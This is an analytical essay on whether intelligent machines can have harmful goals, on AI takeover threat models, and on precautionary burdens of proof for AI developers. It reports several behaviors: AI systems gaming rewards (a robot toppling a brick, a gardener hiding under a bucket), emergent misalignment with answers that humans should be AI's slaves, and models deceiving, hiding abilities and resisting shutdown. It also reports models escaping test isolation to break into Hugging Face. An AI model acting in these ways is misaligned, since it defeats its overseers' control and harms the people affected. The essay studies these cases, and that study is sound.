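Tarsney treats power as the range of results an agent can bring about, including gambles among outcomes. If one option lets an agent bring about everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it than the other. If the option widens the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. More money or computing power might have this effect. Survival usually widens the range too, since an agent that survives can still choose to do nothing.

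In practice, most options open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one an agent with random goals is more likely to choose. For example, an agent might face ten possible outcomes and have two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it give one outcome of its choice a 3 in 12 chance and leaves each of the others with a 1 in 12 chance.

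| | Rule out one outcome | Favor one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that likes every outcome except one | 100% chance of success | 92% |
| Agent that likes only one outcome | 11% | 25% |

An agent that is easy to please prefers the first option and one that is hard to please prefers the second, so to predict a random agent's choice, we need to know something about how agents come by their goals. Tarsney thinks his results are more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost anything is useful for almost any goal.

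These proofs use random goals to represent our ignorance of what goals an agent will have. Tarsney says he has not argued that the goals of real AI agents will be anything close to random, and that those goals might predictably include values that make an agent uninterested in power. The proofs therefore don't provide the premise needed to show that misaligned goals are likely.

Thorstad makes this criticism of an earlier theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). The theorem is about an agent that gets a certain reward in each state it can reach, and what would happen if someone shuffled those rewards among the states. Because being switched off is a single state that leads to no others, most ways of shuffling the rewards favor staying on.

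Thorstad replies with an example in which he could help an old lady across the street or rob her. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, 18 of the 24 ways to assign his four values to the four acts give a crime the highest value, but adding crimes to the list doesn't make him more likely to become a criminal.

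He also imagines replacing the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. An agent that enters Dreamland can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most ways of shuffling the rewards favor going there, so developers could make AI safe by offering it Dreamland. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would see little difference between those states, then the number of states isn't a good guide to what agents will do.

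These examples work well against counting arguments but are less convincing as evidence that a superintelligence would be safe. Thorstad says a superintelligence would need far less than perfect "capacity for moral learning" to conclude that it should shut itself down rather than disempower humanity. But a machine might reach that conclusion without being motivated to act on it. Thorstad refuses to rob old ladies because of what he cares about, and training may or may not lead a machine to care about the same things.

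### Are simple goals easier to build?

Bostrom's bridging premise in *Superintelligence* is that a goal like calculating the digits of pi is technically much easier to build than a goal like human welfare. This premise doesn't depend on counting. It is very plausible if programmers have to write down the goal, because a short program can calculate pi, but nobody knows how to write one that defines human welfare.

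Developers train today's leading systems to predict an enormous amount of human writing, then reward them for behaving as the developers want, rather than writing down a goal. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, points out that such a model needs to understand words like "helpfulness" and "honesty" early on. He thinks this makes its motives more likely to end up involving those concepts. By contrast, early humans had no concept of genes, so natural selection couldn't give them the goal of spreading their genes and instead gave them desires for things like food and sex.

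Carlsmith grants that a model can understand a concept without being motivated by it. But Bostrom's premise was about how hard it is to give a machine a certain goal, and part of the difficulty was getting the machine to represent the goal at all. Language models have made that part much easier. A model that has learned from human writing may acquire the goal of being honest more easily than the goal of calculating the digits of pi, because honesty comes up constantly in what people ask it to do.

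Supporters of the premise could say that training favors simple goals even if programmers don't choose them. One argument for scheming is that a schemer's goal can be very simple, since any goal will do, while a helpful AI's goal has to be complicated. Belrose and Pope object that "simple" has several meanings, and that nobody has shown which one training favors. They add that giving the same answer to every new problem would also be very simple, but trained networks don't do that. A goal that is simple to write down may be complicated for a network that has learned how people talk and think.

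Part of the premise still holds in a different form. Developers can only reward what they can measure, so goals that are easy to measure are easier to train. Thorstad describes a robot-control system meant to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Its developers rewarded it for the height of the top of the red brick when the system let go. It learned to stand the red brick on its end and let it fall. Another system, in a simulated garden, was rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes. It put a bucket over its head so that no dry tomatoes were visible.

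These two goals are strange, but each is close to what the developers wanted and differs from it where they measured it poorly. Neither is an arbitrary goal like calculating pi. So Bostrom's original premise is no longer a good reason to expect misaligned goals in systems that learn from human text. A better reason would be that training gives machines *nearly* the right goals and the difference is dangerous.

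### How precisely does training shape goals?

Even a good reward can produce the wrong goal, because several goals may lead to the same behavior in training. In a 2022 experiment described by a commenter on Belrose and Pope's post, Langosco and colleagues trained a program to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to go right whether or not the coin was there. When the researchers moved the coin to a random place in a couple of percent of the training games, the program learned to look for it, so anyone who knew about the mistake could easily fix it.

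Betley and colleagues' work on insecure code, published in Nature in January 2026, shows that training can go wrong in a much more capable system. According to Nature Asia's Japanese-language summary (2026), OpenAI's model GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code before it was trained on such code, and did so more than 80 percent of the time afterward. On questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, including that humans should be slaves to AI, while the original never gave misaligned answers. Betley and colleagues call this spread of bad behavior from one narrow task to others *emergent misalignment*.

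The effect appears in several leading models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Nature Asia reports that it is still unclear how the bad behavior spreads.

These models could write code and discuss philosophy, so they combined considerable competence with bad conduct. They are better evidence than any thought experiment that this combination is possible in systems at this level. But they aren't quite an example of what the weak thesis describes, because the thesis is about final goals. A model that gives terrible answers to a fifth of the questions and acceptable answers to the rest may not have a stable goal.

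The 20 percent figure is the share of bad answers a model gave to a particular set of questions after it was deliberately trained on insecure code, so it is also not the probability that an AI will be misaligned. Developers don't usually want to teach their models to write insecure code. But the experiment suggests that one kind of accident is more likely than people had thought, because it shows that flawed training data in one area could affect a model's behavior in many others.

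Other researchers have found the effect with different data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data, then tried to undo the damage with two versions of *steering*, a technique that pushes a model's internal activity in a chosen direction as it writes. Both versions used a direction associated with honesty, extracted from the well-behaved model.

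| | Misaligned answers | Average alignment score | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the financial training | 0% | 98.7 | 56.3% |
| After it | 40.7% | 45.2 | 46.2% |
| With the first kind of steering | 24.2% | 60.9 | 79.4% |
| With the second kind | 20.8% | 60.6 | 74.6% |

Steering made the model more honest than it was at the start, but it recovered less than a third of the lost alignment score. The steering direction from the well-behaved model still worked in the misaligned one, so the bad training hadn't erased or distorted what the model had learned about honesty. This fits Dung's point that a system can understand morality without acting on it.

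In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the misalignment caused by narrow training is broad but affects some questions more than others. A model's internal activity before the training partly predicted how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. They also varied the learning schedule, but found no strong cases in which a model learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned in general.

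These results are further evidence against treating an AI's goals as a draw from all possible goals, because what a model becomes depends partly on what it was like before. They don't show that the outcome will usually be good. But if researchers can learn to predict which models will go wrong, and on which questions, they may be able to prevent some of the damage.

### Misalignment that nobody intended

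For a bridging premise, it would be more useful to know what happens when nobody trains a model on bad examples. The coin program is one such case, and Thorstad describes two others. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it came to value the keys as well. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Shah and colleagues trained another agent to harvest trees where they were plentiful. It learned to chop as fast as it could, and in new environments it destroyed the forest.

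These results support the premise that training instils goals imprecisely. Each agent did well in training but had learned a goal slightly different from the intended one, and the difference mattered only in a new situation.

But these were simple programs in small artificial worlds. Thorstad thinks that a language model, which has learned from text on nearly every subject, is much less likely to make such a mistake, and he points out that such a model can explain why hoarding keys would be pointless. A model that can explain this understands the task, but its explanation is only indirect evidence of what it would do. Carlsmith says that current AI systems have sometimes been willing to deceive people, hide their abilities and resist being shut down.

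Some evidence points the other way. Carlsmith thinks fairly basic training methods have given models good behavior that carries over fairly well, though not perfectly, to new situations. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's post gives the example of AI assistants that were trained to follow instructions in English but can also follow them in other languages.

But following instructions in French is an ordinary task, and a model's success at it is weak evidence of how the model would behave if it had a chance to seize power.

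Given these experiments, training will very likely give some AI systems goals or habits that their developers didn't intend. But the experiments don't show how likely those goals or habits are to be dangerous. Both good and bad behavior can spread from training to new situations, and how far they spread depends on the training data and methods. Researchers also look for misbehavior, so published examples aren't a representative sample of how models behave. Carlsmith complains that people who worry about alignment often count each bad incident as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't count the many cases of good behavior in new situations as evidence that it is easy.

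We don't know how these problems will change as systems become much more capable. Thorstad expects mistaken goals to become rarer as systems learn from a wider range of situations, as happened in the coin experiment. Scheming could become more common, because only a capable system can do it, and Byrnes says it was far beyond the program in the coin experiment. A believer in the guarantee could say that all such problems will disappear in a superintelligence. The experiments can't refute that claim, but the arguments for the weak thesis still help to answer it.

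### How much misalignment would be enough?

Thorstad points out that a superintelligence whose training made it care a little too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned, but nobody should expect it to end civilization. He thinks the argument for catastrophe needs the claim that many intelligent agents would probably pursue things like power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control. He calls this claim **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit**.

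Thorstad describes two kinds of misalignment that might be severe enough to lead to catastrophe. An agent might see far too little harm in disempowering people, or it might see the harm but value some other goal so much that achieving more of it would outweigh any harm to humanity. Anyone who offers a bridging premise has to show that training is likely to produce misalignment this extreme. Thorstad says that no known case of a mistaken goal comes close, and that many of the examples involve very simple systems.

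Emergent misalignment weakens Thorstad's point about simple systems. GPT-4o answered sensibly when he asked it about infecting people with tumors, but after training on insecure code, the same model said that humans should be slaves to AI. A model's sensible answer today is therefore limited evidence about how it will answer after more training. But Thorstad can reply that saying such things is very different from carrying out a plan to make them happen.

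Carlsmith arrives at a similar demand by examining Yudkowsky and Soares's argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As he reconstructs it, they argue that training will give AIs a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn rewards, that the world such an AI most wants will be worthless to humans, and that a superintelligence will be able to bring that world about. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, another reply to the book, argues that the book's prediction of alien preferences isn't based on evidence. Carlsmith is more sympathetic to the prediction. He notes that the misbehavior seen so far mostly serves goals that people can recognize, such as finishing a task, but he thinks it quite plausible that the motives of current systems are strange underneath.

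He also grants that if an AI with slightly wrong long-term goals reshaped the world to suit them as well as possible, the result would probably be worthless by human standards. But he thinks developers should aim for an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, which doesn't require its motives to be exactly right. Programs that recognize cats in pictures can make mistakes no human would make but are still reliable enough to use.

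Carlsmith illustrates this with an AI that has learned "schmonesty" instead of honesty. The two produce the same behavior throughout training but differ in certain other cases, and whether the difference matters for human survival depends on what those cases are. The AI is a nuisance if it says false things about an imaginary animal, but a disaster if it starts lying when a lie would help it take control. To show that its strange motives make it dangerous, one would have to show that they lead it to misbehave in the second kind of case. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares do too little to show this.

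Some argue that an AI with many different drives will probably have at least one that is never satisfied, so it will always want more resources. Carlsmith replies that a desire for power doesn't determine what the AI will do. The AI might be content with what it can get by following the rules, object to the methods it would have to use, or fear the consequences of failing. A small desire for more would be decisive only if taking over the world had almost no downside for the AI.

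Carlsmith doesn't think this makes the problem easy. Companies will want AIs that pursue results over years, such as making money, and those AIs will have some reason to seek power. An AI that refuses to lie may find a way to seize power without lying. If a superintelligence has many ways to take over, ruling out some of them won't be enough. Carlsmith says that depending on strange, smarter-than-human AIs to refuse chances to take over "seems extremely dangerous", though he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that it could work.

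For Tarsney, Thorstad and Carlsmith, the case for catastrophe depends mainly on questions other than whether intelligent machines *can* have bad goals. Tarsney says it is unclear whether alignment will be hard. Thorstad asks for evidence that misalignment will be extreme. Carlsmith asks how an AI's behavior will carry over from situations where it can't seize power to situations where it can.

His question is especially hard to answer by experiment. Developers can test a cat-recognition program on thousands of unfamiliar pictures because its mistakes do almost no harm, but they can't safely give a superintelligence thousands of real chances to take over the world.

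## When removing the presumption is enough to justify precaution

Someone who has given up the belief that intelligence makes a machine good might go on to draw any of these conclusions:

- **Likelihood:** AI will probably cause a catastrophe.
- **No inference:** nobody can infer that a machine is safe from the fact that it is highly intelligent.
- **Precaution:** developers should have to show that a system is safe before they go ahead with it.

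The weak thesis directly supports "no inference", at least where the inference depends on a guarantee, but it doesn't support the claim about likelihood. It also can't establish the precautionary conclusion on its own, because that conclusion is about what people should do and the thesis is about which minds are possible.

Precaution matters most for policy, because people who disagree about the odds of catastrophe could still agree on it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, argues from likelihood instead. In *The Problem* (2024), it claims that a superintelligence is "very likely" to pursue the wrong goals, and that the expected outcome is human extinction if researchers build one with anything like current methods. Anyone who believes this already has a strong reason for precaution without a special rule about the burden of proof, so the argument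 that follows is for people who don't believe it.

### The argument for precaution

1. High intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. (This follows from the weak thesis.)
2. So a superintelligence might have harmful goals, and its intelligence doesn't show otherwise.
3. If it did have harmful goals, the harm could be extremely severe and impossible to undo. (This is the premise about **stakes**.)
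4. Anyone who proposes to do something that might cause severe and irreversible harm should first have to show that it is safe enough. (This is the rule about the **burden of proof**.)
5. So developers should have to show that a superintelligence is safe enough before they build it, and they can't do this just by pointing out how intelligent it will be.

The weak thesis implies neither premise 3 nor premise 4. Premise 3 depends on the claims about losing control and instrumental convergence, so someone who thinks people could always switch the machine off will reject it. Premise 4 is a rule about conduct, and someone who thinks inventors should be free to proceed until a critic demonstrates harm will reject it.

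The thesis does block one way of meeting the burden. Under premise 4, the young Yudkowsky couldn't have gone ahead just because he expected a superintelligence to be moral. But few developers today defend their systems this way. They point to their training methods and test results, which the weak thesis doesn't address.

### Presumption and the burden of proof

Richard Whately, an English logician, brought these terms from law into the general study of argument in his *Elements of Rhetoric* (1828). A presumption in favor of a view means that the view stands until someone gives a sufficient reason against it, and the burden of proof falls on whoever attacks it. Whately stressed that this doesn't make the view probable. He compared a person who has the presumption on his side to troops in a fortress, who may be strong enough to hold it but lose if they fight in the open.

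The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued in *On Presumption* (1983) that a presumption tells people how to proceed when they have to act without knowing the truth. A court, for example, treats a defendant as innocent until the prosecution proves otherwise, and would do so even if most defendants were guilty. One reason to adopt a particular presumption is that it will usually be right. Another is that wrongly presuming the opposite would be worse, as many people think punishing the innocent is worse than freeing the guilty.

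A society could therefore treat a new AI as unsafe until its makers show otherwise, without believing that it probably is unsafe. Undercutting leaves people with no view either way about the machine's goals, and they can follow this burden rule in the meantime.

Lawyers also distinguish the burden of *production*, which falls on whoever has to supply evidence, from the burden of *persuasion*, which falls on whoever loses if the evidence doesn't settle the matter. The law also sets a *standard* of proof, such as "more likely than not" or "beyond reasonable doubt". "Developers should have to show that AI is safe" could mean that they have to hand over test results, or it could mean the much heavier requirement that they not proceed if the results are inconclusive.

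Environmental policy is the best-known source of the idea that severe, irreversible harm affects the burden of proof. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage shouldn't postpone cost-effective measures because full scientific certainty is lacking. This is a mild version of the **precautionary principle**, since it only stops people from using uncertainty as an excuse. The 1998 Wingspread Statement, written by scientists and activists, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

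A small calculation shows why severity should matter. Suppose a disaster would cost *L* and has probability *p*. A safety check costs *c* and would prevent a fraction *e* of such disasters. The check is worth its cost on average if

*p* × *e* × *L* > *c*, or *p* > *c* / (*e* × *L*)

Suppose the check costs 1 unit and would prevent half of the disasters. If a disaster would cost 100 units, the check is worthwhile when the chance of disaster is above 2 percent. If a disaster would cost 10,000 units, a chance above 0.02 percent is enough. The worse the possible harm, the less evidence of danger people need to justify a check.

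Irreversibility strengthens the case for precaution, since developers can usually end a delay but nobody can reverse an extinction. Engineers made aircraft safer by investigating crashes, whereas a disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to investigate it. But delay also causes irreversible losses, since people may die of diseases that an earlier AI would have cured, and a case for precaution has to include these losses in *c*.

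The possibility of error is also a reason to settle the matter with a rule rather than case by case. *Principles for the AGI Race*, a forum post by Saunders, recommends following principles that would work in many possible worlds, including ones "in which you are wrong". Developers who are sure that a machine is safe may be unable to tell whether they are right or deluded, and a burden of proof applies in either case.

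### Who has to argue about intelligence and goals?

Some defenders of the orthogonality thesis use the burden of proof differently. In an online discussion of Armstrong's work, one participant said that the burden is "definitely with whoever wants to assert that superintelligence tells us anything about goals". On this view, we shouldn't infer anything about what an agent wants from its superintelligence without a specific argument for doing so.

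Another participant answered that people have to build a superintelligence through a long and complicated technological effort, and that developers will put that effort only into machines that are useful and that they know how to make. A superintelligence is therefore not a random sample from all possible minds. If we learn that an agent is superintelligent, we also learn something about its goals, which probably derive from the goals of the people who made it.

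The answer is good, and the first participant accepted it as an example of the specific argument he had asked for. But it depends very little on intelligence. The machine's intelligence is evidence of its origin, just as an expensive watch is evidence of a skilled watchmaker, and its origin is the evidence about its goals. The argument would work just as well for a very sophisticated machine that wasn't intelligent. It belongs with the expectation that developers will build in good goals, which the weak thesis never undermined.

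It also doesn't show that future machines would be safe. The same participant predicted that their goals would cluster around maximizing profit and values centered on human beings. A superintelligence whose only goal was profit might be very bad for people. A machine's goal can also derive from its makers' goals without matching them, as happened with the program that learned to run right instead of collecting the coin.

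A third participant thought that the thesis has little substance once people say which kind of intelligence they mean. He argued that a machine that reaches adult human ability by absorbing human culture will also absorb the human idea of a stupid goal. He called the thesis trivially correct, and only in the sense that people who know nothing about a mind can't attribute any qualities to it. He was right that details about a system should replace general claims about all minds, but the general claim is still useful to anyone who has no details. And a machine could absorb the idea of a stupid goal and still be willing to pursue one.

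Anyone who claims that superintelligence makes benevolence likely has to argue for it, and so does anyone who claims that it makes hostility likely. This burden of proof is about what to believe. The conclusion that developers must prove something before they build a machine also requires premise 4, which is about action and depends on what would happen if the developers were wrong.

### Does the argument prove too much?

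No person, government or technology is guaranteed to be good, and Caplan remarked that no creature is automatically nice. If the lack of a guarantee were enough to shift the burden of proof, couples would have to show, before having a child, that the child won't become a tyrant. Nobody accepts that, so the lack of a guarantee can't be enough.

The objection works against anyone who infers the conclusion from premise 1 alone. High intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals in children either, so if premise 1 were enough to establish the conclusion for machines, it would also be enough for children.

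It is less effective against the full argument, because people demand precautions when the stakes are high. Drug companies, unlike furniture makers, have to run trials before selling a new product. Constitutions limit good governments as well as bad ones, and voters can insist on courts and elections without proving that a particular president is wicked.

Defenders of precaution can add that a superintelligence would be more capable than a person, and its mistakes would be harder to correct. A superintelligence beyond human control might need nobody's cooperation and would not grow old, whereas a tyrant eventually dies and depends on soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey.

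But the burden of proof must depend on the probability of harm and the effects of precaution as well as the stakes. A few children have grown up to cause the deaths of millions, and that harm was irreversible. People still don't put the burden of proof on parents, because the chance that any one child will do this is minute, no test could identify the child in advance, and a ban on having children until somebody invented such a test would end humanity.

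Requiring extreme stakes also fails to exclude far-fetched cases. Suppose a baker wants to try a new strain of yeast. The yeast could conceivably mutate into a disease that kills everyone, which would be as severe and irreversible as any harm an AI could do. If "might" in premise 4 covers everything conceivable, the baker has to prove that the yeast is safe before baking a loaf.

The rule can also contradict itself. The philosopher Neil Manson pointed out in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002) that if a merely possible catastrophe is enough to justify a remedy, people can usually imagine a catastrophe that the remedy would cause. For example, refusing to build a superintelligence might conceivably leave humanity without a cure for a plague that the machine would have cured. The refusal then also needs a proof of safety, so the rule forbids both building the machine and refusing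 to build it.

If human extinction is infinitely bad, *L* is infinite and the threshold *c* / (*e* × *L*) falls to zero. Any nonzero chance of extinction then justifies any finite cost. This applies to the yeast as well as to AI, so assuming an infinite loss doesn't help distinguish them.

### A minimum probability

The argument therefore needs some minimum level of risk. Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, includes a condition of this kind in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), which limits the principle to outcomes that are realistic. With a minimum added, premise 4 applies only to actions whose chance of causing severe and irreversible harm is more than negligible, and the argument gains another premise:

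- **Minimum risk:** the chance that a superintelligence would have harmful goals and cause such harm is more than negligible.

The weak thesis can't supply this premise, because it is consistent with any probability of bad goals, however small. One forum commenter read the thesis as advice not to bet on good goals at arbitrarily long odds, and added that good goals might still be very likely. That reading is about right, since a person could accept the advice and still bet on good goals at a million to one.

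So the case for precaution also needs a bridging premise, but a much weaker one than the claim that misaligned goals are likely. Suppose someone believes that intelligence tends so strongly towards goodness that 95 percent of superintelligences would be good. She should still support precaution, because a 5 percent chance of bad goals is far from negligible when the stakes are this high. Supporters of precaution therefore don't have to refute her view.

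The superforecasters' estimate of 0.88 percent is far below Robins's own, but it is still 44 times the 0.02 percent minimum in the example where a disaster costs 10,000 times as much as the check. Their estimate isn't limited to machines with harmful goals, so the relevant chance could be lower, but it would have to be more than 44 times lower to fall below the minimum.

How much precaution this justifies depends on how much harm the precaution would do. Suppose a long ban on advanced AI would certainly prevent the disaster but would do a hundredth as much harm as the disaster. The ban would then be worthwhile only if the risk were above 1 percent, and the estimate of 0.88 percent falls just short. That estimate could still justify a less harmful measure, such as mandatory testing.

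The many people who distrust all such numbers can ask instead whether anyone has seen a milder form of the danger. Nobody has for killer yeast, but researchers have repeatedly trained AI systems that learned goals or habits nobody intended. Those experiments are a good reason to treat misaligned AI differently from killer yeast, though they don't show that catastrophe is likely.

If developers had to prove that harmful goals were impossible, they could never succeed, because testing cannot rule out every possibility. A critic who rejects a careful safety argument merely because the machine *could* still have harmful goals makes the same mistake as a factory visitor who doubts that objects are the color they appear merely because the lighting could be colored.

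### Safety cases at OpenAI

In late 2026, two leading AI companies were asking for evidence of safety earlier than before, and the reasons they gave show which kind of argument they rely on.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most advanced). Ideally, this would be a **safety case**, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that the company already prepares "explicit safety cases" before training runs that it expects to increase capability significantly, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026). Altman said older frameworks had focused on releasing finished models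 and hadn't covered what happens during development.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed in November. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026) reports that the document divides a model's life into research, staff use and public release. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model if the evidence is insufficient. This is close to the precautionary conclusion, because a lack of evidence counts against going ahead.

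OpenAI's reasons are mostly things it has observed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August, names two developments that "underscored the growing risks". One was an incident in July, when OpenAI models in a cybersecurity test escaped the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face. The other was early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed in September, after more tests, that it could.

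The test results measure capability and provide little evidence about goals. The July incident does concern conduct, and it supports the minimum-risk premise far better than a thought experiment could, though it was nowhere near a catastrophe. It doesn't show that the models had harmful final goals, because an agent that only wants to do well in a test may have a reason to break out of it.

One part of the policy does resemble an argument from a missing presumption. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI holds that research hasn't yet made alignment reliable enough to prevent harm on its own, so the company depends on isolation and monitoring during training. A model at that stage hasn't finished its safety training and may take many actions that no human checks individually. OpenAI declines to assume that such a model is safe, without claiming that it is probably hostile. But this means declining to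 assume that OpenAI's own training has worked, whereas the weak thesis is about whether intelligence is enough to make a model safe.

The policy has two weaknesses as a burden of proof. First, OpenAI itself decides whether the evidence is good enough, whereas in a court someone else would judge. An internal advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board check the decision. Second, OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

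If nobody can yet write a convincing safety case for a superintelligence, strictly requiring one amounts to a ban until somebody can. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* seems to accept this for deployment, since it states that "obviously" no one should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them robustly. A looser requirement would let work continue with a weaker safety case. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes the company's latest proposal, which would require developers to show adequate safeguards at each successive level of capability but does not specify the first threshold or how a developer would pass the check.

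### Amodei's mandatory risk assessments

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, refused to support binding rules based on possibility alone. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he recalls that Anthropic could see in 2023 and 2024 that AI *might* one day misbehave in ways that threatened humanity. Nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so laws written then might have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. Anthropic supported only transparency, under which developers would disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents.

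By June 2026, when the essay appeared, Amodei thought that "the risks are clearly here" and that it was time for binding rules like those for aircraft. His main evidence was the hacking ability of an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview. He had less evidence of serious risks from machines that act on harmful goals of their own, and wrote only that these "may not be far behind". He also warned against getting ahead of the evidence, and reserved stricter measures for systems that threaten humanity as a whole.

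In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks the risk of disaster from AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it and whether they will hold it back when something seems wrong. He rejects the idea that developing AI is a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He believes good choices can make the risk very small, though never zero, but he gives no numbers. In the simple model of risk, his claim is that *m* is partly up to the developers, which is a good reason to make them assess it.

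Amodei's proposed law would do that. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) reports that companies would have to complete a risk assessment each time they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test the models, and the government could block training or release if a model posed an "unacceptable risk". Amodei argues that the rules should be compulsory because one careless company could endanger the public even if all the others behaved well.

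Anthropic also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and the model's alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. The company therefore took a precaution before that model had done anything wrong, though it already had plenty of reason to be careful because of its own and other companies' models.

Amodei's proposal puts a lighter burden on developers than the precautionary conclusion does. They would have to produce the evidence, but the government would apparently have to find the risk unacceptable before it could stop them. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) describes an October draft with a similar structure. Under that draft, the government could block a release if it determined that the model imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people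 or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The figures set a minimum for the harm and "imminently" a rough minimum for the danger, which would exclude the killer yeast. But if the tests of a model were inconclusive, its developer could presumably release it.
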